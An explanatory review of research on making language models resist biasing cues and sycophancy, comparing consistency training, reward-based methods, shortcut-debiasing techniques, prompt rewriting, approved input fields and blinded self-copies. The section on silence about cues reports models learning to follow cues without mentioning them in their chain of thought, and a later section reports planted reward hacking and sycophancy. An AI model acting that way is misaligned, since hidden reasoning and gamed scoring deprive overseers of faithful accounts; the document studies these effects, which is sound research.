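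Both methods reduced the effect of the trained cue in both models, and BCT reduced it more. On the five new cues, the two methods helped Llama about equally. For GPT OSS 20B, RMCT lowered average cue following, but BCT made no significant difference, mainly because of the post hoc prompt. This prompt, the only cue in the set with more than one turn of conversation, puts a wrong answer into the model's side of the chat, and BCT made the model significantly more likely to stick to that answer.

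Much of the difference between the methods therefore depends on one cue, and it also seems to depend on the training data. When training included wrong few-shot examples as well as wrong arguments, the methods reduced the effect of the remaining cues by comparable amounts. RMCT may still be the safer choice for a model like GPT OSS 20B, but two models and a few cues are not enough to show that it transfers better in general.

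The questions were also so difficult that the original models answered only 11% to 13% of the clean questions correctly, so many of their answers must have been guesses. The researchers counted how often an answer moved to the cued option by comparing one sampled answer with the cue and one without. A model that picked that option 20% of the time, with or without the cue, would appear to move toward it on 16% of questions (80% × 20%) by chance, and away from it on another 16%. In the experiment, moves away from the cued option were rare compared with moves toward it, so chance can explain only a small part of the effect.

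### Silence about cues that still work

Unlike the other methods, BCT directly trains the text of the chain of thought. The saved responses came from clean prompts, so none of them mention a cue. BCT therefore trains the model away from a response such as "The user suggests B, but the evidence favors C", which mentions the cue and resists it, just as it does from a response that follows the cue. The model can learn to resist cues and, separately, not to mention them. If it learns the second more thoroughly than the first, it will follow some cues without mentioning them. Imran and colleagues call this *obfuscation*, though the model may simply be imitating responses that had no cue to mention, without intending to hide anything.

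The measure was the share of responses that referred to the cue, counting only questions on which adding the cue had moved the answer to the cued option. After BCT, this share fell substantially in both models, both for the trained cue and for the average of the five new ones. Control models trained only on clean prompts kept roughly their original rates, so further training alone did not cause the drop. After RMCT, the share did not fall significantly for any new cue, and in GPT OSS 20B it rose for the black squares cue.

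One objection is that successful training could lower this share without any obfuscation. Suppose 100 answers move to the cued option before training, 80 because of the cue and 20 by chance. If the model mentions the cue in half of the 80 and none of the 20, the share is 40%. Suppose training then cuts the 80 to 20 and leaves the 20 chance moves unchanged. The share falls to 10 out of 40, or 25%, even though the model still mentions the cue in half of the answers that the cue changed.

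This may explain part of the fall on the trained cue, where BCT had the larger effect on answers, but it does not explain the results on the new cues well. BCT and RMCT reduced the new cues' influence on Llama by similar amounts, so chance should have lowered both shares about equally, but only BCT produced a substantial drop. For GPT OSS 20B, mentions fell even though BCT did not significantly reduce the influence of the new cues on average.

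RMCT puts less pressure on the reasoning because its reward depends only on the final answer. Two answers that both resist the cue earn the same +0.14, whether or not they mention it. But the reward can still discourage mentions indirectly if they are more common in answers that follow the cue. In the earlier example, suppose the model mentions the cue in 30 of the 40 answers that follow it and in 15 of the 60 that don't. The 45 answers with a mention earn an average of −0.09, while the 55 without one earn an average of +0.08. Training would then favor answers that don't mention the cue. Imran and colleagues found a significant fall in mentions after RMCT in one case, the trained cue in GPT OSS 20B, but their results don't show whether this indirect effect was the cause.

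Imran and colleagues also cite Drori and colleagues (2025) on two other ways that rewarding only outputs can hide information in the reasoning. A model may carry a habit from its answers over to its chain of thought. Harmless-looking reasoning can also make harmless-looking answers more likely, and rewarding those answers then reinforces that style of reasoning too. Imran and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for mentioning cues, but did not test it. This reward would work directly only for cues that the developer can recognize.

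The practical loss from obfuscation is hard to judge because the researchers counted as a mention any text that would not make sense without the cue, including vague references that a reader who didn't know about the cue might miss. BCT may therefore remove fewer useful warnings than the fall in mentions suggests. But mentions also fell for types of cue that were absent from training, and a developer who hopes to discover an unlisted bias by reading the chain of thought depends on those mentions. Imran and colleagues argue that ACT also discourages the model from mentioning cues, since it trains the model to process a cued prompt as if there were no cue, but they measured the effect only for BCT and RMCT.

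## What the trained resistance covers and what it costs

The papers that introduced BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT used different models, data and tests, so their results do not show which method works best. They also tested only cues that pointed to wrong answers. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues compared all four methods on the same data and included cues that pointed to right answers. Every method reduced the influence of the cue used in training, but right cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

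### Four methods on the same data

The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer such as "I believe the answer is B". The suggestion was right for 239 of them. They tested the models on 465 new questions, using the suggested-answer cue from training and five other types of cue that were absent from training. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

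The table shows harmful-cue following in percent, on questions that the model answers correctly without a cue.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new cue types | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new cue types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 55 | 56 | 42 |
| BCT | 12 | 42 | 35 | 42 |
| ACT | 24 | 48 | 24 | 33 |
| AttCT | 26 | 49 | 27 | 35 |
| RMCT | 9 | 28 | 4 | 19 |

Resistance to new cue types was weaker in every case. BCT left Llama's average unchanged, but the effect of the post hoc prompt fell by 17 points and that of the wrong argument rose by 23. The wrong argument also became 9 points more effective on Gemma. Chua and colleagues had found the wrong argument's effect hard to reduce in GPT-3.5, but BCT had not increased it there.

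RMCT has the best figures, but its lead on Gemma is partly an artifact. After RMCT, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions when no cue was present. A model that always answered D would be right only when D was correct, and no cue could move it to another letter, so its measured rate of following harmful cues would be zero. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues shifted the original Gemma's letter preferences to match those of each trained version. Compared with these adjusted models, RMCT reduced the effect of new cue types by 19 points and BCT by 16. On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead.

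When the researchers repeated the original RMCT experiment with the same prompts and settings, they also found a smaller benefit than in the original. After training, the trained cue moved 36% of answers, down from 65%, compared with about 14% in the original logs. Rounding the model's weights during evaluation may explain part of the gap.

On Gemma, a control model trained on its own answers without any cues showed two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue. On Llama, the same control training increased cue following. So it is hard to predict how even ordinary further training will change a model's biases.

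### Right cues lose influence too

Helpful-cue following is the rate at which a model follows correct cues on questions it gets wrong without a cue. Gupta and colleagues called a method selective if it reduced helpful-cue following by at most half as much as it reduced harmful-cue following.

No method came close. RMCT lowered Llama's helpful-cue following by 47 points and its harmful-cue following by 38. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, helpful-cue following fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as harmful-cue following. In the eighth, BCT on Llama, the ratio was 3.6 because harmful-cue following barely fell.

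These two rates come from different questions, so the researchers also tested right and wrong cues on the same questions. The model had answered all of them wrongly without a cue. The original Gemma followed right cues 62% of the time and wrong ones 57%. After BCT, the rates were 6% and 5%. For Llama, the rates were 58% and 56% before RMCT, and both were 5% after it.

The original models had therefore hardly distinguished right cues from wrong ones on these questions, which isn't surprising, since they did not know the answers. The trained models also failed the comparison across different questions, which is a fairer test because a model could pass it just by deferring to the cue when it is unsure and keeping its own answer when it is confident.

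How much this matters depends on how often users are right. Llama answers about 55% of the questions correctly by itself. With the cue before the options, it follows wrong cues on roughly 40% of the questions it would get right and follows right cues on roughly 60% of the questions it would get wrong. Suppose that users suggest an answer to 100 questions and are right with probability *s*, whether or not the model knows the answer. The model loses about 55 × (1 − *s*) × 0.4 correct answers to wrong suggestions and gains about 45 × *s* × 0.6 from right ones. The gain is larger when *s* is above about 45%, and the untrained model would then give more correct answers than a model that ignored users completely. In practice users may often be wrong on the same questions as the model, which would raise the threshold.

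### Why the objective cannot teach trust

All four training objectives use the model's behavior on the clean prompt as the target, whether or not the user's suggestion is right. A model that ignores every suggestion therefore satisfies them perfectly.

BCT also trains the model to reject some correct suggestions. On the 239 training questions where the suggestion was correct, Gemma's saved answer contradicted it 144 times and Llama's 114 times.

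Ignoring the cue was also a reasonable lesson to draw from this data, because the suggestions were right about 20% of the time, less often than a random guess among four options (25%). A model can learn when to trust a cue only if some cues are more reliable than others and the prompt contains some sign of which ones.

Gupta and colleagues tried two changes to the saved answers in BCT to make the training more selective. *Bayes-BCT* treats the suggestion as evidence from a source that is right with probability *r*. For a question with K options and a suggested option *h*, it samples the saved answer *a* with probability proportional to:

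p₀(a) × r if a = h, and p₀(a) × (1 − r) ÷ (K − 1) otherwise

Here p₀(a) is the probability that the original model gives answer *a* on the clean prompt. Suppose it is 60% for A, 20% for B and 10% each for C and D, and the user suggests B. With *r* = 0.8, the weight of B is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and that of A is 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.04. After rescaling, the saved answer is B 75% of the time, even if A is correct. With *r* = 0.25, all the weights shrink equally, so the method is the same as ordinary BCT. The researchers tried 0.5 and 0.8, both far above the actual reliability of the suggestions.

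*Gold-gated BCT* uses an answer key to ensure that every saved answer is correct. It keeps saved answers that are right, corrects wrong ones if the suggestion was right, and discards the remaining questions.

Both changes preserved more of Gemma's tendency to follow helpful cues, but also more of its tendency to follow harmful ones, and neither met the standard for selectivity. Neither clearly reduced Llama's tendency to follow harmful cues. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that both changes would help on Gemma.

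The likely reason is that the answer key is available only during training. Afterwards, the prompt contains a question and a suggestion, but nothing that shows whether the suggestion is right. Gold-gated BCT can reward the model for using its own knowledge of the answer, but not for detecting some feature of good suggestions, because they look just like bad ones. The method also discarded over 40% of Gemma's training questions, judging by the published counts, so part of the weaker effect may come from having less data.

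### Cues after the answer options

All the training cues came before the question, but someone asking for help could just as easily write the question and options first and add a guess at the end. Gupta and colleagues put the same cues in four places and measured the percentage by which each method reduced harmful-cue following. A negative figure means the cue became more effective.

| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | After the final instruction |
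|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

Cues after the options were stronger to begin with, but this does not explain the difference. Among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often in either place, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after. New wordings mattered little when the cue stayed before the options.

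Only RMCT on Llama still worked well after the options. The figures for RMCT on Gemma again depend heavily on the preference for D. A stricter count that accounts for this preference gives reductions of 18% and 10% in the last two columns, compared with 36% and 14% for BCT.

ACT and AttCT probably fail here for the same reason they were weak against inserted openings, which is that a cue at the end does not change how the model processes the question before it. BCT compares only text, and its failure seems easier to avoid. When the researchers spread the training cues over all four positions, BCT removed 93% of the effect of cues after the final instruction on Gemma and 55% on Llama. But on Llama, the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%. Chua and colleagues had varied the cue position in their original training, so the worst BCT figures in the table do not apply to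 their version.

The training also left the underlying mechanism in place. Gupta and colleagues had earlier found a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Resetting these heads to their state on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. ACT and AttCT mostly changed earlier layers, so they seem to reduce what reaches the heads. Any cue that gets past the early layers can still affect the answer through them.

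After another 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, cue following rose in all the trained models. It also rose in the original models, by 10 points in Gemma and 14 in Llama, so most of the increase may be unrelated to consistency training. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a model after this training should test it again.

The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and only 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched. Their predictions for Bayes-BCT and gold-gated BCT were wrong. They also wrongly expected BCT to transfer best on Gemma and every method to halve the trained cue's effect there, though AttCT fell just short. The central findings are more secure than this record suggests. Both models lost right cues in every training run, as predicted, and the effect of position was large for most methods. But the models are small and answered without reasoning,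 while BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason first. It is unknown whether a large reasoning model would lose right cues to the same extent.

### Cues that are right half the time

Gupta and colleagues suggest that correct cues might stay effective if the training did not reward ignoring them, and point to *Epistemic Independence Training* (EIT), a method that rewards correct answers (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Making Bias Non-Predictive*). EIT uses reinforcement learning on two-option questions, each with a claim about majority opinion, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The claim is right for half the questions and wrong for the rest.

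Apart from 0.1 for a properly formatted response, the rewards are:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is wrong | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| The claim is right | 1.0 | −0.3 |

Wang and colleagues argue that the best strategy under these rewards is to ignore the claim entirely. This is true for a model that is certain of the answer, but a model that is guessing does better by rejecting the claim. Its average reward is (1.5 − 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.6 if it picks the other option, and (1.0 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.25 if it follows the claim. More generally, the rewards favor disagreeing with the claim unless the model is at least 61% sure that the claimed option is right.

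The even split also depends on having only two options. With four, a claim that was right half the time would be twice as accurate as a random guess, so a model would benefit from using it.

The split does seem to keep a model from learning to oppose the majority. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, only on wrong claims, it kept its original answer more often when a claim was wrong (84% of the time, up from 64%) but less often when a claim was right (71%, down from 90%).

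The main results for Qwen3-4B come from 432 questions in subjects not used in training. The table shows accuracy in percent. Without a cue, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.4%.

| Cue | Right cue, before EIT | Right cue, after EIT | Wrong cue, before EIT | Wrong cue, after EIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (trained) | 83.8 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 83.3 |
| Authority | 82.5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
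| Irrelevant remark | 78.8 | 77.5 | 45.9 | 85.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that EIT preserves performance when the cue is right. But a model that ignored every cue would also score higher on questions with right cues if training had made it better at answering alone. Comparing accuracy with and without the right cue shows whether the cue still helps. For majority opinion, the right cue added 6.8 points before training and 7.5 afterwards, so it remained useful. For authority, the benefit fell from 5.5 points to 3.5. The irrelevant remark, when it was "right", added 1.8 points before training but lowered accuracy by 6.9 points afterwards.

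The same comparison makes the transfer to authority look weaker. Wrong authority claims lowered the model's accuracy by 3.9 points before training and by 8.8 points afterwards. The gap grew because accuracy with these claims rose only slightly, while accuracy without any cue rose more. The model did keep its original answer more often after training, 73% of the time instead of 69%.

The irrelevant remark produced the largest reported transfer, a gain of 39 points, but this result may be unreliable. The untrained model's two accuracy figures for this cue are identical in the validation and test results, which used different questions, so one pair may be a copying error. The published examples, such as a remark that someone collects stamps, also don't mention an answer option, so it is unclear how such a remark can be right or wrong. On medical questions, the untrained model kept 96% of its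 answers when the remark was added, which left little to improve.

Training did not reduce the option-order bias. Before training, the model was right 93% of the time when the correct answer came first and 48% of the time when it came second. After training, the figures were 90% and 41%. BCT had also left this bias almost unchanged in GPT-3.5.

In a separate test where authority claims were always right, their benefit rose from 7.3 to 12.7 points. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model verifies authority claims. But the test contained no wrong claims, so a model that believed every authority would have scored even better. EIT may still improve on consistency training for majority opinion, where it removed most of the effect of wrong claims while preserving the effect of right ones. But it needs an answer key, so it can't be used for questions that nobody can check.

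### Planted faults that grew stronger

Consistency training may have another drawback, because it uses the model's own behavior as the standard. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when that behavior is already bad. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including ACT and BCT.

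*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests. *Emergent misalignment* is harmful behavior that spreads beyond the narrow examples, such as risky financial advice, that caused it. The table shows the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points, over 20 runs per entry.

| Planted fault | ACT | BCT |
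|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of its 20 runs, and BCT in 7 of 20, which could be chance. The five other methods also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

This seems to contradict earlier results, in which ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier models mostly behaved well on clean prompts, whereas theirs were already so sycophantic that their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. It isn't obvious how this applies to their own example, in which the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no suggestion that the model could agree with.

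They also propose that consistency training weakens faults that show up in varied ways and strengthens those that always look the same. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacking varied widely. The proposal fits these results, but two faults are not much evidence for a general rule.

The danger is probably smaller for finished assistants. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models but had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned versions. Still, if an unknown bias affects a model's answers on both clean and cued prompts, consistency training may make the bias more stable.

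### Unsupported pressure and real evidence

The loss of right guesses matters less if the model still responds to evidence. The comparison of the four consistency methods did not test whether it does, but studies of other remedies for sycophancy suggest that those remedies can also weaken a model's response to evidence.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, evidence means a relevant note, such as a passage from Wikipedia, and pressure means the user suggesting a different answer without giving a reason. The researchers trained four open models on pairs of responses in which the better one kept a correct answer under pressure.

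On a set of fact-checking questions, this training made Llama-3.1-8B give in to pressure 33 points less often, but it also made the model correct itself 54 points less often when given the note. On questions about less well-known people and things, the same kind of training reduced giving in by 42 points and raised correction by 10. Across the four models and four sets of questions, the training reduced giving in to pressure in 12 of 16 cases. Some measure of correction fell in 9 of those 12, though a few of these drops were tiny, such as 1.2 points.

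Training on both goals together worked better, and improved both in 9 of the 16 cases. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in to pressure before training, gained least. It improved on both goals in only one of its four question sets.

Remedies that involve no training can have a similar drawback. Shapira and colleagues gave models system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and did not mention other sources. The models deferred less to the user, but they also adopted fewer suggestions from sources described as trustworthy. In the four commercial models, the two reductions correlated at 0.87. Some of those suggestions were wrong, so not every rejection was a loss, but the effect was much broader than the prompts' wording.

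Some evidence suggests that models can learn to resist bad persuasion without rejecting good persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal compared three kinds of training. Models trained only to resist became bad at accepting correct answers from others, and models trained only to accept became worse at resisting wrong ones. Training on both gave the best accuracy on an even mix of good and bad persuasion. When a strong and a weak model discussed a question, their accuracy had depended on which spoke first, but after the balanced training it was high in either order.

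This is more encouraging than the results for gold-gated BCT, which also used correct answers to decide what the model should learn. One possible reason is that persuasion can include an argument, which a model can check against what it knows, while a bare suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B" gives it nothing to check. If so, training can teach a model to judge the support for a claim, but it can teach at most how much weight to give bare suggestions on average.

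## Methods that need no named feature

Consistency training needs at least one known cue, and it often protects only weakly against other kinds of cues. Other methods don't require the developer to name a cue. They use a model's errors to find troublesome examples, limit the text that reaches the model, or disturb the model's internal activations during training. The developer still has to supply something, such as a few labeled examples, a list of permitted inputs, or a description of bad behavior.

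### Features that a model learns quickly

Most research on using a model's errors to find undesirable features concerns *classifiers*, models that sort inputs into fixed categories. A classifier can learn a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the category in the training data but isn't a good reason for choosing it. For example, in several collections of sentence pairs, words like "never" are common when the sentences contradict each other, so a model can do well just by looking for such words.

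Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tried to weaken shortcuts without identifying them. They expected a model to learn shortcuts early in training, because shortcuts tend to be simple. To check this, they added a number to 30% of their training pairs, usually the code for the correct category. Early in training, the language model BERT already relied on this number, classifying almost every test pair correctly when the number was right and almost every pair wrongly when it was misleading.

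In one method, a copy of the model trains on a small sample (2,000 sentence pairs in one task) and so learns mostly shortcuts. The main model then trains on the full dataset. In the simplest version, each example has a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the copy gives to the correct category. If the copy gives the correct category a probability of 95% in one example and 10% in another, their weights are 0.05 and 0.90, so the second example counts 18 times as much as the first.

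On pairs such as "cat caught a mouse" and "mouse caught a cat", which share their words but not their meaning, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.6%, almost as high as the 69.2% from a method designed to target shared words. On ordinary pairs, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%, probably because many of the examples with low weights were easy but useful.

The method assumes that undesirable features are simple and that models learn them quickly. This seems reasonable for shared words or the word "never". It is less plausible for influences that depend on a combination of details, such as the racial gap in hiring that Karvonen and Marks found.

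### Training again on the errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use errors instead of confidence. They train an initial classifier briefly, collect the training examples that it gets wrong, and train a final classifier that gives those examples extra weight. The final classifier minimizes:

λ × (sum of the losses on the collected errors) + (sum of the losses on all other examples)

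Suppose 1,000 photographs show waterbirds and landbirds, and the background (water or land) matches the bird in 950 of them. The initial classifier relies on the background, so it misclassifies 40 of the 50 mismatched photographs but only 10 of the others. With λ = 20, the mismatched photographs have a total weight of 40 × 20 + 10 = 810, and the matching ones have 10 × 20 + 940 = 1,140. The background now matches the bird in 58% of the weighted data, down from 95%, so relying on it helps the final classifier much less.

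The researchers evaluated the method by dividing each dataset into *groups*, such as waterbirds on land, and measuring accuracy on the group where it was lowest. The table shows this *worst-group accuracy* in percent. The last column is for Group DRO, which concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss and needs a group label for every training example.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
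|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Hair color | Gender | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | Negation words | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| Toxic comments | Mentions of demographic groups | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. However, the evidence from the two language tasks is weaker than it appears in the table. In the sentence-pair task, the worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the errors, so the errors barely identified it. In the bird photographs, by comparison, the worst group made up 1.2% of the training data and 19.1% of the errors. For toxic comments, balancing the toxic and non-toxic examples worked about as well as Group DRO, so the improvement there may have little to do with finding the right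 groups.

### Labels for choosing the settings

Just Train Twice trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose settings such as λ and how long the initial training ran. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for birds and from 81.1% to 40.6% for hair color. Both results are below those of ordinary training in the table, but the comparison is a little unfair because they also used group labels to choose the settings for ordinary training.

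The labeled set can be small. For birds, 119 labeled photographs were enough, though using half as many lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. But somebody still has to know that the background matters in order to label it, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody could create such labels for an unanticipated feature.

Utama and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their settings from the training data alone. They looked for a copy that got 60% to 70% of unseen examples right and was very confident in over 90% of its predictions. This seems a better approach to unknown features, but they derived the rule from experiments with a planted shortcut, and their main tests covered shortcuts that researchers already knew about.

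Choosing settings can be even harder with real data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods, not including Just Train Twice, on nine image datasets. In eight of the datasets, the smallest groups had only eight training images and two validation images, which made the choice of settings unreliable. A classifier that is right on 40% of a group has a 16% chance of getting both validation images right, so a developer who compares 100 such classifiers can expect about 16 to look perfect on that group.

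Four of the five methods required labels for the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels with a tool that clusters images by which parts influenced the classifier, but the labels were good enough to use in only five of the nine datasets. In some failed attempts, the tool sorted tissue samples by a black bar across the image, or portraits by background color, instead of by the intended shortcut. Delzer and Bender counted these as failures, but they could have been useful discoveries for a developer looking for unanticipated features.

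The remaining method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, needs no group labels and gave the best average accuracy across groups in six of the nine datasets. It edits an image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. This approach could suit prompts well, since a person can often tell that an edit should not have changed the answer without having predicted the edit. However, the teacher in these experiments was a second classifier, trained on data without the shortcut. A human expert would have to judge thousands of edits, or at least a large sample of them. The method also left accuracy unchanged at 75.4% on one set of cancer images, and the researchers could not find out why.

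### When one shortcut replaces another

Methods that don't target a particular feature may have an advantage, because a model that stops relying on one shortcut may start relying on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. In one of their datasets of car pictures, the background and a nearby object both tend to match the type of car. If training makes the background useless, the object still predicts the answer and may be easier to learn than the car's shape.

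*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) gives an extreme example with four shortcuts drawn on small pictures. Each shortcut matched the correct category 95% of the time and had a stronger influence than the picture itself. The researchers tried all 16 combinations of shortcuts to correct, and worst-group accuracy stayed at its lowest level for 13 of them. Among the combinations that left at least one shortcut uncorrected, only correcting all but the weakest gave a useful improvement, to 22.1%.

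This experiment also shows that testing one feature at a time can mislead. When a single shortcut pointed to the wrong category, accuracy mostly stayed at 93% or higher because the other three still pointed to the correct one. The reliance on shortcuts became clear only when two of them pointed to the wrong category at once.

Training data with several shortcuts is not always worse than data with one. *MiMu* (2025) describes image classifiers that relied heavily on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. When the training data contained both shortcuts, the classifiers relied less on the background, and their performance usually fell between the results for each shortcut alone. Removing the watermark could therefore do harm by making the classifiers rely more on the background again.

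It is unclear how often this happens in language models. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, lists the interaction between shortcuts as a question for future research and notes that unknown shortcuts make it harder to answer. The experiments of Utama and colleagues provide some evidence, though the differences are small. Correcting only for shared words lowered accuracy on two of four other collections of sentence pairs by about half a point each, while their general method improved accuracy on all four, by 1.1 points on average. The stronger effect of wrong arguments on Llama after BCT might be another case, but Gupta and colleagues did not show that the model had replaced one cue with another.

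### What mixed data cannot reveal

No algorithm can, in general, find the undesirable features in ordinary training data without labels or assumptions. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the task of finding *invariant* features, whose relation to the correct answer stays the same across different sources of data, such as hospitals or years. If data from all the sources is mixed with no record of where each example came from, no method can reliably identify the invariant features without further information or assumptions.

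For example, suppose a bank has equally many loan records from two cities and wants to predict repayment from two yes-or-no features, the applicant's payment history and writing style. Payment history predicts correctly 80% of the time in both cities, while writing style predicts correctly 90% of the time in one city and 70% in the other. Within each city, the two features make their errors independently. In the combined records, both features are right 64% of the time, only payment history 16%, only writing style 16%, and neither 4%.

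If writing style were instead right 80% of the time in both cities and payment history varied, the combined records would have the same percentages. So the bank could not tell from these records which feature to trust in a third city, but it could if each record included the city.

Methods such as Just Train Twice replace the missing information with an assumption about which examples a classifier gets wrong. That assumption doesn't help the bank, because both features are equally simple and equally accurate in the combined data. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a related result by Chen and colleagues that methods that infer groups require, roughly, that the groups differ in how strongly the misleading feature predicts the answer and that the correct answers be equally balanced in each group.

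The proof does not rule out finding biases in a deployed model. Developers can edit a prompt and run the model again, which gives them information that a fixed dataset lacks. But they still have to decide whether the edit should have changed the answer. They cannot decide this from invariance alone, because an applicant's ethnicity might predict repayment equally well in every city, and a bank should still not use it.

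Error-based methods have a further drawback for prompts, which is that they need correct answers. Hiring decisions and open-ended advice often have none.

### Rewriting the prompt

A different approach is to keep undesirable features from reaching the model. *System 2 Attention* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) had a Llama 2 model rewrite each prompt to leave out opinions and irrelevant material, then answer from the rewritten version alone. On trivia questions that came with a user's opinion, this recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the opinion. It also helped with arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence.

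Rewriting could also remove features that are hard to delete one by one. A request to restate a patient's message in plain, neutral prose could fix typos, remove extra white space, and tone down dramatic language, even if nobody had identified these as problems.

This approach relies on the rewriting model's judgment of relevance instead of a list, and that judgment may also be biased. A model that defers to a professor's opinion might keep it in the rewritten prompt as useful background. It might also leave out an allergy that seems unrelated to the question, and the answering model could not detect the omission. Because relevance depends on the task, a general instruction to remove irrelevant material will sometimes be wrong.

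Developers can measure part of this problem by having people compare a sample of original and rewritten prompts and count the facts that the rewriting lost or changed. They can also insert cues into the original prompts and check whether the cues still change the answers after rewriting. The same rewritten prompt can serve both checks, but the comparison of facts matters more, because a rewriting model that deleted nearly everything would pass the cue test.

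### A list of approved fields

For a narrow task, a developer can list the inputs the model may receive instead of listing those it may not. A bank assessing a loan application, for example, could give the model only the applicant's income, debts, payment history and requested amount, always in the same order and layout.

If *f(x)* stands for the approved fields extracted from a prompt *x*, the model answers from *f(x)* alone. Two prompts with the same fields therefore produce the same probabilities for every answer:

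if f(x) = f(x′), then P(answer, given f(x)) = P(answer, given f(x′))

This is a stronger guarantee than training can offer, because it covers every feature outside the fields, such as how formally the applicant wrote, a stray symbol or a mention of religion, as well as features nobody has thought of. But it doesn't cover how the fields are filled in. If a language model extracts them from a letter, the letter's style may influence what it extracts, so a form with numbers and fixed choices is safer. A free-text field, such as the purpose of the loan, lets tone and suggestions influence the decision again.

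An approved field can also act as a *proxy*, meaning that it carries information about something the developer left out. Suppose a form includes the applicant's district, and half the applicants live in each of two districts. A minority group makes up 60% of the applicants in the northern district and 20% in the southern one. If the model approves 60% of northern and 70% of southern applications, it will approve 62.5% of applications from the minority and 66.7% of the others, a gap of about 4 points, even though its input doesn't include group membership.

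The college names in Karvonen and Marks's anonymous résumés may have acted as a proxy for race. Developers can rarely remove every proxy, since income and work history can also be related to race or gender. They therefore still need to compare outcomes between groups, but only for the fields on the list, which makes the task much smaller.

The other drawback is lost information. A medical form without a field for recent travel could omit the fact that explains a fever. A developer can estimate this loss by comparing the model's accuracy on full and restricted inputs, if there are enough cases with known answers. Even then, the sample may lack rare but important facts. The approach suits repeated decisions such as loan approvals better than a general assistant, whose developer cannot know in advance which facts users' questions will require.

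### Asking a blinded copy

A model can also consult a copy of itself that lacks the biasing information. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found that telling models to ignore a candidate's race or gender, or to pretend not to know it, did not remove the bias and sometimes made it worse. Models made fairer decisions when they had access to a blinded copy's answers.

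A model told to ignore a piece of information has to estimate what it would have answered without it, which is difficult when the information has already affected its processing. A blinded copy doesn't see the information, so it gives that answer directly. Consistency training uses the same comparison but trains the model in advance to give that answer. Using a blinded copy for each new prompt avoids the side effects of further training but requires at least one extra call to the model.

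A copy of the model can still be biased by information left in its prompt. A person or program that removes this information has to know what to remove. If the model writes the copy's prompt itself, it can leave out things that no developer listed, but probably only those it recognizes as biasing. It might delete a job candidate's gender but keep a description of the company that changes how much other details affect the answer. The prompt's wording can also reveal information that should be hidden, for example if the model asks the copy to confirm an answer the user suggested.

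The model may also overrule its blinded copy. This can be right, because the removed information might have been relevant, and an auditor can examine the disagreement. If the blinded copy approves an application and the model with all the information rejects it, either the removed material or random variation between answers made the difference. Repeating both calls several times would help to separate the two.

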